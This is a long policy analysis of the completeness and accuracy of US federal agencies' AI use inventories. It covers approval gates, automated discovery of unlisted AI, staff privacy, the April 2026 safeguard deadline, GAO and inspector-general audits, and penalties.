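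These figures describe only what agencies wrote in their plans. OMB did not require the plans to address every point, so an agency could have left out a good procedure. An agency could also get credit for a procedure that nobody followed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess whether the measures were effective. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was harsher in its review of 31 plans, *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, which criticized vague language and unhelpful descriptions of inventories.

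Some of the new plans that agencies wrote in 2025 are more specific. The table shows how four agencies say they keep their inventories current. The last column applies the earlier freshness formula, again with λ at 0.5, and assumes that each check corrects every error and that readers see the corrections immediately.

| Agency | Regular check | Updates between checks | Best average freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
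| GSA | Yearly request to all offices | Offices report new capabilities and retired systems | 79% |
| Agriculture | Data call twice a year | Staff can update the list at any time | 88% |
| OPM | Quarterly review by the board | Staff update entries as projects advance | 94% |
| Labor | Quarterly reports from offices | Offices report changes once they know of them | 94% |

The real figures are probably lower, since a board that reviews a whole inventory in one meeting is unlikely to verify every answer. The figures also describe the agencies' internal lists, and the public may still have to wait for the yearly release.

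Other agencies were still making plans. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to develop procedures for collecting its AI uses accurately and comprehensively during fiscal year 2026, according to its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). The Department of Labor's quarterly reports were not yet mandatory, but the department wrote that it would require them through a future change to its internal manual.

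Some bureaus may not use a procedure that headquarters already has. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general urged the department's components to implement its existing process for identifying and tracking AI uses.

Staffing is likely to limit all of these plans. Wang and colleagues found only 20 agencies that had requested full-time staff to support their chief AI officers. Apart from the Defense Department, each asked for one to nine people. A small office can run a data call, but it can't examine every software request in a large department, so existing security and purchasing staff must do most of the work at a gate.

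### Delay and evasion

The main objection to gates is that they slow down useful technology, and agencies have complained about this for years. In 2024, several told the government they were waiting for cloud services to get through FedRAMP, its central security review programme. FedScoop found that the Energy Department repeated the complaint a year later in almost the same words, and said its staff could not get the latest AI tools as a result. OMB has told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and HHS is trying to speed up its security authorisations for AI.

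These complaints are evidence that security reviews cause delay, but not that recording a system does. An official can write down a tool's name, owner and purpose in a few minutes, while a security review may require tests and documents from the supplier. An agency could issue an inventory number as soon as an office applies, then take as long as necessary to complete the review. Harmless tools could go ahead with only the number. This would also fit OMB's instruction to use existing processes where possible, because the number would be one more box on a form the office already has to fill in.

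Faster authorisation and better records are compatible. For example, the Department of Homeland Security wants to move towards continuous authorisation, according to the National Law Review. Repeated security checks could give the department more chances to spot AI that a supplier has added since the first approval, if reviewers look for it.

Evasion is a harder problem. If approval takes months, staff may use a public chatbot on their own phones, call a working system a pilot, or describe AI as ordinary software. The Social Security Administration has blocked general access to outside generative AI services, which makes them harder to use on its network but can't stop staff from using them on personal devices. A more demanding approval process could therefore make an agency's inventory tidier while leaving more AI out of it. A quick recording step and an approved tool that is good enough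 for most work both reduce the temptation to evade. Neither removes the incentive to avoid a high-impact label, because the safeguards that come with the label require extra work.

By October 2025, a board at the Department of Agriculture had reviewed more than 30 proposals for generative AI and let over two dozen proceed to an exploratory phase. The figures don't include how long applicants waited or how many offices never applied, so they aren't enough to judge whether the review delayed projects or led offices to evade it.

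The case for gates rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, since neither the agencies' plans nor the reviews of them measure how many missing systems a gate finds. A department could test a gate by introducing it in stages. For example, it could require an inventory number for every AI purchase in ten randomly chosen bureaus, leave ten similar bureaus on the yearly data call, and search all 20 for unlisted systems after a year. The search would need to cover personal accounts and features inside existing software, or the gate could appear to work when people were only avoiding it. The department should also record how long each approval took so that officials could weigh the systems found against the delays.

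## Automated discovery of AI in use

To learn whether an approval gate works, a department has to find the AI that nobody declared. Automated discovery finds some of it by searching records the department already keeps, such as network logs, bills and lists of installed software, for signs of AI. An office that ignores a data call asking what AI it uses will still appear in these records. But each kind of record covers only some AI, and most show very little about what the office is doing with it.

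### Six sources of traces

Single sign-on lets staff log in to many services with one work account. Code dependencies are the ready-made libraries a program needs to run.

| Source | AI it can reveal | AI it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections from the agency's network to a known AI service | Models on a user's own machine, laptops outside the network, services reached through an intermediary |
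| Single sign-on | Logins to an AI service with a work account | Personal accounts, tools without a login, AI features in a product staff already use |
| Cloud and model bills | Paid use of a model, often with the volume | Free tools, products with AI included in a flat price, models on the agency's own computers |
| Software on devices | Installed assistants, programs that run models locally | Websites, scripts that need no installation, personal devices |
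| Code dependencies | In-house programs that load an AI library | Code outside the shared store, programs that call a model without such a library, suppliers' code |
| Purchase records | Products the agency bought as AI | Free tools, in-house systems, features a supplier adds later |

Adding more sources has limited benefit because several of them have the same gaps. If a case-management product sends files to a language model, the supplier's servers usually make that connection, so the agency's logs show only staff using the product as before, and the bill may not change. Personal accounts are just as hard to trace. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with critical infrastructure, lists personal accounts and AI features inside larger platforms among the things that make it harder for an organisation to see its own AI.

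A search designed for chatbots may also miss older kinds of machine learning. A risk score like ICE's Hurricane Score, which affects how officers supervise people, can run on an internal server without contacting an AI company. A search of code dependencies might find the statistical library behind the score, but it would also flag every budget forecast that used the same library.

### Agents that staff build themselves

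An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, for example by running commands on the user's laptop. An employee can write one in a few dozen lines of code, so a search for purchases or installed products may miss it.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well AI agents can be found on Windows computers. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but ordinary software does the same when it downloads and installs components. Canale and Soulis call a program that behaves exactly like an agent but contacts a non-AI service its "behavioural twin". A detector that considers only behaviour has to flag both programs or neither.

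Besides a program's behaviour, Agent Detector checks which service the program is contacting against a catalogue of AI services. It also looks for installed tools and settings files, and checks Windows' history of programs that have run. Its developers tested it five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two simpler rules that used only behaviour flagged every harmless twin. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs.

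Its main weakness was that it often missed agents that didn't run continuously. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated sites, so the tool relies on Windows' temporary record of the names that programs have looked up, which lasts one to five minutes. An agent that ran on and off appeared in only about one scan in three. If that rate held and the scans were independent, all eight hourly scans in a working day would miss the agent about 4% of the time. They could easily miss a script that runs for a few seconds once a month. The tool also missed agents that used an undeclared relay or ran in a Linux environment inside Windows, and it can't find an agent that runs entirely in a supplier's cloud, because such an agent leaves nothing on the laptop.

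The test was small, and the researchers designed both the tool and the agents, so the results are better evidence of where detection fails than of how often it would succeed in a real office.

Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could make unapproved tools multiply, because agents write scripts and some of those scripts run agents. In their model, the number of tools grows exponentially if existing tools create new ones faster than the organisation retires them. If every 100 tools produce ten more each month and the organisation retires five, the total grows by 5% a month, on top of whatever staff add. Nobody has measured how fast tools create other tools, and they present the model as an argument about thresholds, not a forecast. If they are right, a list of every script would soon be unusable. An agency would do better to list the agent and its purpose in the AI inventory and leave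 the scripts to its security staff.

### Reconciling the traces with the inventory

Traces improve an inventory only if someone compares them with it and resolves the differences. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect traces from every source for the same period, with the date, product and office for each.
2. Merge traces of the same system. One chatbot may appear in the login records, on an invoice and in a list of installed software.
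3. Match the results to inventory entries, using a persistent identifier if there is one and the product and office if not.
4. Sort the remainder. A trace without an entry may be an unrecorded system, and an entry without a trace may be a ghost.
5. Assign each case to a named official in the office concerned.
6. Set a deadline for that official to add an entry, correct one, mark the system as retired or explain why nothing needs to change.

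Reconciliation, the third step, is much better at finding missing products than missing uses, because traces identify products while the US inventory lists uses. For example, if an office has one entry for drafting letters with Copilot and later starts using Copilot to summarise benefits interviews, the new logins will match the old entry, so nobody will investigate.

An invented example shows how to judge the results. An agency has 100 AI systems in use and an inventory of 70 entries. Sixty entries describe systems in use, and the other ten do not. The agency searches its records for traces of AI use and merges them, which gives the following result.

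| | In the inventory | Not in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| AI in use, traces found | 48 | 24 |
| AI in use, no traces found | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary software or abandoned tests, traces found | 0 | 18 |
| Ghost entries, no traces found | 10 | none |

The search found traces of 72 of the 100 real systems. It also produced 42 alerts about possible unrecorded systems, and 24 of these (57%) were real. Once officials add those 24, the inventory will cover 84 of the 100 systems instead of 60.

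Officials should be more careful with the possible ghosts. Of the 22 entries without traces, only ten are ghosts. The other 12 describe working systems that the search couldn't detect, so deleting all 22 would remove more valid entries than ghosts.

A broader search would find more systems but also produce more false alerts. Suppose the agency also flags every program that uses a statistical library, and finds five more AI systems among 100 new alerts. It has now found 77% of its systems, but only 29 of its 142 alerts, or 20%, are real. The extra work may still be worthwhile if one of the five is a risk score for immigration cases.

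In practice, the agency would learn what share of alerts were real by investigating them. But it could not calculate the share of systems found, because it wouldn't know about the 16 that were neither listed nor traced. To estimate that share, it would need a separate manual search, such as a thorough inspection of a random sample of offices.

### Weekly scans of ordinary IT

*BOD 23-01*, a binding directive that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October 2022, gave federal civilian agencies until April 3, 2023 to start automated discovery of networked devices every seven days. Agencies must also be able to begin a special search within 72 hours of a request from CISA and report the results within seven days of that request. An AI office could use a similar power if a widely used model turned out to be faulty.

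Weekly checks would almost eliminate the errors that come from waiting for the next data call. At a λ of 0.5, the freshness formula gives an average freshness of 99.5% for weekly checks, compared with 79% for yearly checks. With weekly checks, a "model version" field that changed six times a year would still be correct 94% of the time, if the logs recorded the true version rather than an alias.

However, the directive does not require agencies to look for AI. It covers devices with a network address and excludes containers, which are temporary packages of software, and online services managed by another company. Microsoft Copilot is one of those services, so an agency could comply fully with the directive without learning anything about its most common AI assistant.

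Frequent scans can also produce inaccurate lists. In August 2020 GAO examined federal monitoring tools at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. The tools updated their records automatically as devices joined the network, and the agencies said they had found hardware they hadn't known about. But at one agency, about 40% of the devices in one part of the network had at least two identifiers, a rate at which 1,000 devices would appear in the records as 1,400 or more.

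Linking devices to the systems they supported was also difficult with these tools. The aviation agency had about 200 systems but had linked its hardware to only six of them, although its staff said a dozen main systems supported all the others. The health service had recorded no such links in the tools. Its own documents listed them, but in a format the tools couldn't readily use, and its staff said they lacked the resources to enter them by hand. An AI inventory would have the same problem if discovery found a model but nobody could say which programme it served.

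Fixing the identifiers was difficult. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the monitoring programme, carried out all six recommendations GAO made to it in 2020, including one on unique identifiers. Yet in GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), 16 of 23 agencies still reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Seven said they had to correct data by hand for their security reports, three of them every time. Five found that the programme did not help at all in managing what they kept in the cloud, where much of their AI is likely to be.

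Even so, 22 of the 23 agencies said the programme had helped reduce their exposure to attack, so a list with duplicates was still useful. But GAO had earlier put the programme's cost at around $10 billion through 2031. No AI office will get a budget like that, which is a good reason to add AI to the searches that security staff already run.

Network scans also need support from other methods. In GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026), six departments described how they had looked for equipment from Chinese companies that the law bars agencies from buying. All six searched their hardware lists and scanned their networks, three also checked purchase records, and the Defense Department sent people to inspect its cameras. That 2019 inspection found more than 300 banned devices connected to the department's network and more than 1,000 that were not, so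 a network scan alone would have found about a quarter of them at best.

Some equipment was hard to recognise, even when officials knew it was there, because it carried another company's brand. The Treasury learned about some of its banned cameras from a criminal investigation into the seller. A language model inside a supplier-branded product is hard to recognise for the same reason, so the agency may have to make disclosure a condition of the contract.

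More than three years after the deadline for weekly discovery, Starks (2026) reported in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators thinks CISA lacks a full view of the assets that civilian agencies manage. The coalition was mainly concerned with the equipment that runs buildings, which falls between chief information officers and facilities managers. Its members have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but Starks also cites a September 2026 GAO report which found that most civilian agencies had not carried out OMB's 2023 requirements for networked equipment of this kind.

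### Measurements of unrecorded AI use

Surveys suggest that many employees would not answer a data call truthfully. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy and 61% said they had avoided revealing their AI use. These figures don't measure missing inventory entries, because an employee can break policy by putting confidential data into an approved tool, and one who hides their use may be using a chatbot the employer has already listed. A security vendor's estimate that organisations are aware of only about a third of their AI is even weaker evidence, since it comes from customers of the vendor's own discovery product.

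*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI use that goes unrecorded, based on written answers from 357 Swedish physicians who used AI at work. The researchers had asked how AI had changed the physicians' work and were surprised to read about tools that employers had not approved. Most of these physicians used ChatGPT, through personal accounts on their own devices. Some asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis or for help with a rare disease.

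The survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show what share of all physicians do this, and the answers date from the winter of 2023–24. But it provides a good example of serious AI use that automated discovery would probably miss. When a doctor uses ChatGPT on their own phone, the use doesn't appear in the hospital's login records, bills or software lists, or in its network traffic if the phone is on a mobile network. The physicians did describe this use when they were asked an open question and promised anonymity. An agency could run a similar survey alongside its technical search to learn what kinds of use its inventory is missing, though it wouldn't learn which office to contact.

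Banning unapproved tools doesn't solve this. Rader and Brownstein, two researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, write in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (2026) that even well-resourced hospitals struggle to keep up with new tools, and that staff work around an institution that responds slowly. Offering a good approved tool would move some of that use onto systems where the hospital can count it, but the hospital would still have to find out what staff used the tool for.

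### Fields that a machine can fill

Logs can show that a system exists, which product it is, when staff first and last used it, and how often. Some of these facts would fill gaps in the US inventory. OMB no longer asks when a retired use ended, but an agency could take the date from the last login or the last request to the model. The volume of use would help an overseer tell a chatbot with three users from one with 10,000. It would not show how many members of the public the system affected, because an officer might send one request or 20 about the same person.

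Automated discovery gives stronger evidence that a tool is in use than that it has been retired. A tool that staff use once a year to allocate grants will leave no traces for the other 11 months and look retired, so a person should confirm a retirement before the inventory shows it.

People also have to supply each system's purpose, effects on the public, safeguards and high-impact label. A language model could draft some of these answers from project documents, and it might well detect that an office had started using an assistant on benefits cases. But the label depends on how much weight an official gives the system's output, which logs rarely record. The office that runs the system should approve the answers, and someone outside that office should check the label.

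### Privacy and staff monitoring

Automated discovery is a form of staff surveillance, even when its purpose is to improve an inventory. A list of who contacted which AI service, and when, could show a manager that an employee had used a chatbot at midnight. Chat logs are far more sensitive because they can contain patients' details, legal advice or an employee's complaint about a manager.

A practical objection is also that punishing staff for what a search finds would push some of them to use AI on their own phones, where the agency can't find it, as a slow approval process would.

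Canale and Soulis designed their detector with these problems in mind. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice about the organisation's policy and records that the user has acknowledged it. It doesn't read anyone's work or block anything. This is less intrusive than reading chats, but the tool still links a named person to a piece of software every hour, so it needs limits on who can read the results and how long the agency keeps them.

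An agency doesn't need employees' names for most of the inventory. It can count users by office, contact the head of the office about an unlisted product and delete the individual records once the case is closed. It should tell staff about the search beforehand and promise not to discipline anyone for a tool they declare by a set deadline, except for serious misconduct.

Reading conversations is harder to justify, though it may be the only way to discover that staff have started using an approved chatbot for more serious work. A reasonable compromise would be to tell users that their conversations may be analysed, then analyse a small sample from approved tools with names and other personal details removed. Asking users to pick a purpose from a short list when they start a conversation would be less intrusive, but people in a hurry will pick the first option. A more complete inventory would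 not justify searching employees' own phones. The agency should rely on anonymous surveys to learn about AI use on those phones, even though some systems will stay unlisted as a result.

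## Whether deadlines, audits and publicity correct the record

An agency can find unlisted AI in its own records and still do nothing about it. Outside pressure is supposed to prevent that, and in the United States it comes mainly from deadlines, auditors and journalists. The clearest test so far was the deadline of April 3, 2026. By then, agencies had to apply the minimum safeguards that OMB had ordered for high-impact AI a year earlier, or safely stop using it, and record in their inventories how they had complied. OMB encourages agencies to correct their inventories throughout the year, but this was the only correction it required between yearly releases.

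### The April 2026 deadline

Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most work to do, with 94 deployed, high-impact uses, about 41% of the government's total. Its first 2025 file had no safeguard answers for any of them. VA uploaded a new version around the deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 uses and moved the other four from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, so the nine questions no longer applied to them.

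VA published 810 new answers in about ten weeks. It may have done most of the work earlier without publishing it, or it may have rushed. Either way, readers now had specific statements to question. The four moves could also be genuine, because an agency that can't finish a safeguard is supposed to stop using the tool. To confirm that, someone would have to ask the staff who had been using the four tools.

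Das and colleagues found that VA's new answers were still missing from the combined file OMB released on April 14. The deadline also did not cover most of VA's high-impact AI. Oliverio reported in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) that VA listed 215 high-impact uses in June. If 90 were deployed, the other 125 were at stages where VA doesn't have to answer.

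FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared some of their replies with their files. Results elsewhere were more mixed than at VA.

| Agency | What FedScoop found around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Added risk levels for the first time in this cycle, with one use labelled high-impact |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short and kept one high-impact use, with monitoring and independent review unfinished |
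| State | Retired one high-impact pilot and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| General Services Administration | Published its file late, without risk levels |
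| Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update |

Some of the lower labels may be right. The two Energy uses were versions of Microsoft Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the department may have been too cautious about an office assistant in its first file. A deadline gives officials a reason to review labels they chose quickly. But if they were only correcting mistakes, some labels should have gone up, and all three changes that FedScoop described in April lowered the label. These were examples, so they are grounds for suspicion but don't show how many labels moved in each direction. Energy did not reply to FedScoop's questions.

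Agencies sometimes disclosed more in their updated files than through their press offices. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own file listed two of those guardrails as incomplete. A State Department spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any AI, but its file listed one high-impact use as newly retired.

EPA's unfinished use should have had a waiver or been switched off, but FedScoop found hardly any waivers in the inventories. One of the few was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which didn't need one because the Department of Energy had labelled the tool not high-impact.

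The agencies that posted nothing are harder to judge. Before the deadline, FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that the FBI had nine high-impact uses, including face recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments. The Justice Department posted no update in April, so the public could not tell from the inventory whether the FBI had finished the assessments, stopped using the tools or kept using them without the assessments.

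### Two agencies that revised their files

EPA's revisions are unusually easy to follow because they are dated. EPA first released its 2025 inventory on February 10, 13 days late. It posted a new version on April 7, apparently the one with the lower label for the records system, and replaced the spreadsheet again on May 4. Its page doesn't describe the changes or link to the February original. The page also offers a plain-text file dated April, so someone who downloads that instead of the spreadsheet may miss whatever EPA changed in May.

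The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its update in July, more than three months late. It filled in most of the missing safeguard answers for its high-impact uses, of which it has more than 50. FedScoop compared the new file with the January one and described changes to ten entries. Six became more informative:

- DHS marked four uses as retired. They were the Hurricane Score, a résumé screening tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a coding tool at Customs and Border Protection, and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water.
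- ICE's interview translation tool changed from pre-deployment to deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, became high-impact and gained safeguard answers.

The public file would otherwise not have shown the retirements until the next yearly release. ICE had only started using the résumé tool in January 2026, so someone who read only the yearly editions could have thought ICE used it for twice as long as it did.

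Three entries lost information: those for the AskTSA assistant, the mobile identity tool and a licence-plate tool. DHS lowered the mobile identity tool's label without explanation. ICE moved the licence-plate tool back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard answers, which had all been "in progress". OMB exempts a pilot only if it is limited in scale and duration, among other conditions. ICE did not explain how a tool operational since September 2025 had become a limited trial.

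The tenth entry shows a better way to lower a label, because DHS gave a reason that critics can dispute. DHS decided that the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use with face recognition to detect visa fraud, was not high-impact. It said the tool works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for any decision.

The July file also left a gap that a later update can't fill. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had been happening since April to the uses with no published safeguards. Either the safeguards existed and DHS hadn't published them, or its staff were using tools they should have stopped using. A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, which is a better excuse for a late file than for missing safeguards.

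### What became of the auditors' recommendations

In December 2023, GAO recommended that 15 agencies complete and correct their inventories. It still listed all 15 recommendations as open in mid-2024. EPA said it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy. Transportation supplied an inventory written under an earlier year's instructions, so it would have to start again. OMB has changed the form almost every year, so an agency that is slow to correct its old answers may have to answer different questions.

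GAO separately recommended that DHS verify its entries. It later closed that recommendation because of guidance DHS wrote in October 2024. Under the guidance, an inventory manager in each part of the department is responsible for accuracy and has to consult people who know each system. A central official then reviews the entries.

This is a sensible procedure, but GAO's published reason for closing the recommendation doesn't mention checking any entries under it. The House scorecard for software licences had a similar weakness. Fifteen months after writing the guidance, DHS still gave the wrong stage for the translation tool in its January 2026 file. It also listed the Coast Guard system as a pilot, although the system had been operational since September 2024. The offices may have given the reviewers wrong answers, or the reviewers may not have asked.

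In February 2026, GAO found that the same January file contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This was an improvement on DHS's 2023 inventory, in which GAO had found gaps. But GAO's finding was only about whether the information was present, and at least two entries listed the wrong stage.

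Critics object that even a complete entry can reveal very little. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. For example, when asked about monitoring the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", EconoTimes reported. It gave no monitoring results and no error rate. ICE stated that it does not test or evaluate the models behind the app, which Customs and Border Protection operates.

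This is partly because OMB's form has no question about how often a system is wrong, though agencies can volunteer the figure. According to Oliverio, VA reported 98.12% accuracy for a tool that fills in forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and said staff had used it on more than 181,000 forms. If the rate applies to whole forms, about 3,400 contained an error. A congressional aide could ask what happened to those veterans' claims.

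The Small Business Administration (SBA) produced an AI inventory in March 2026 after years of missing them. It was two months late, and GAO was auditing the agency at the time. The audit may have helped, but the inventory omitted a fraud-detection pilot that the agency's inspector general later found. In May, GAO recommended that the SBA set up procedures for reporting its AI, and the SBA agreed. In September, the inspector general made a similar recommendation, for a process to collect every use across the agency, and the SBA agreed to that too, Bracken reported.

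### Why checking for blanks rewards filling them in

An audit that checks only for blanks can give a higher score to a less accurate inventory. Suppose an agency has 20 deployed, high-impact AI uses and has finished impact assessments for 12. If it writes "yes" in the impact assessment field for those 12 and leaves the other eight blank, the field is 60% complete and every answer is true. If it writes "yes" for all 20, the field is 100% complete but eight answers are false.

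The agency could write "in progress" for the eight, which would be honest and pass the check. But after April 3, writing "in progress" meant admitting that a deployed use had missed the deadline. An official who wanted to keep using the tool then had a reason to change the answer to "yes", lower the label or call the tool a pilot.

Asking for the document behind each answer removes most of this incentive. For *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the USDA Office of Inspector General picked eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and requested the paperwork showing how officials had classified them. It found that officials had not performed or documented the reviews as required.

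The same inspection found that the department had met its duty to publish an inventory every year, but that nobody could verify the inventory as complete and accurate. Both findings can be true because the duty is only to publish. The department relied entirely on a yearly data call, although its 2025 plan had described two a year. Of its 82 operational uses, 73 had started without a security authorisation, so an approval gate at that step would have missed nearly 90% of them.

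The inspectors recommended a process for continually reviewing and updating the inventory. The department promised to introduce a checklist for IT purchases by June 30, 2026, to confirm that each AI purchase had an inventory entry and an impact decision. The USDA Office of Inspector General accepted the plan. Like other purchasing checks, the checklist would cover only purchased systems. It also wouldn't prompt anyone to revisit old entries, so the department could carry out the plan in full and still have an outdated inventory.

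### Audits that look for unlisted systems

GAO went further in an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published in March 2026. It tested the IRS's internal inventory for blank fields and inconsistent dates, then looked for systems missing from it. Auditors read IRS documents for signs of AI and interviewed the officials responsible for anything not listed.

IRS officials said contractors were providing several AI tools to help build criminal cases. None of these tools was in the inventory, so checking it for blank entries could not have found them. More than a quarter of the uses that were listed had no information about their benefits to the agency.

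The IRS had begun 43 AI uses before its first public inventory in August 2022 but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. It added another 27 several months after work on them began, and 11 took a year or more. In November 2022 it began work on a system to identify employees and other users who might be insider threats, but it did not list that system until June 2025. Officials blamed changing definitions and the time it took to tell offices about the rules. Any agency could easily check for similar delays by comparing each use's start date with the first edition of the inventory that lists it.

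GAO proved that entries were missing from the inventory but could not estimate how many. Its auditors followed leads, so they were most likely to find systems that someone had written about. If they had also searched a random sample of IRS offices, they could have estimated the share of AI that the inventory missed. That would have added work to an audit that already took almost two years. By the time GAO published the audit, the inventory it had examined was nine months old.

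A quicker check is to compare an agency's internal list with its public one. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 uses on its internal list and 49 on its public list. The rules allow agencies to withhold sensitive uses and research, so a gap isn't necessarily wrong, but auditors can ask for the reason behind each omission. EconoTimes reported that the DHS inspector general found 66 uses on the internal inventory that the department had excluded from public reporting without a formal justification. This method can't find a system missing from both lists.

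### What publicity has changed

Journalists have been better at finding individual systems than at getting inventories corrected. After 404 Media reported on Mobile Fortify, DHS included the app in its next inventory. But that was the first inventory due after ICE started using the app, so DHS might have listed it anyway. California's second list was longer than its first and followed criticism from CalMatters, but the state had also questioned agencies more closely.

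Campaign groups have mostly worked on the rules and the quality of entries. New America urged DHS to keep publishing its inventory, and DHS has done so, though the law required this anyway. Staff at the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised the July update in detail, but so far their criticism has mainly explained the changes to readers, since DHS had given few reasons for them.

Publicity favours systems that make good stories. Reporters have more reason to look into an app that scans faces on the street than a model that sorts benefit claims, although the model may affect more people. News stories can also add errors. The headline on Oliverio's article described 367 AI systems "operating" at VA, but the inventory includes uses that the department has retired or not yet deployed.

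### Penalties

The inventory law and OMB's guidance set no penalty for a missing or false entry. An official who knowingly wrote a false answer could in principle be prosecuted under the general law on false statements, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, and most of the known errors look like neglect or a generous reading of the rules. GAO and the inspectors general can only recommend changes. Congress has tended to respond by requiring more reporting. In May 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report on its AI every year, as Bracken noted, although the law already required the agency to publish a yearly inventory.

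The one serious sanction is OMB's instruction to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards. In practice, it puts the most pressure on agencies that honestly list a system, label it high-impact and admit that its safeguards are incomplete. If an agency leaves the system out or labels it not high-impact, nobody reading the inventory will know that the agency should have stopped using it.

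OMB could reduce this imbalance by treating late reports more leniently than omissions that auditors find. An office that reported an unlisted system itself might get 60 days to complete its safeguards, while one that auditors caught would have to suspend the system at once. But suspension could also do harm. VA's high-impact uses include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams, and patients shouldn't lose a useful check because an official failed to file a form. For systems like these, OMB could instead block the office's next AI purchase until it had corrected the inventory.
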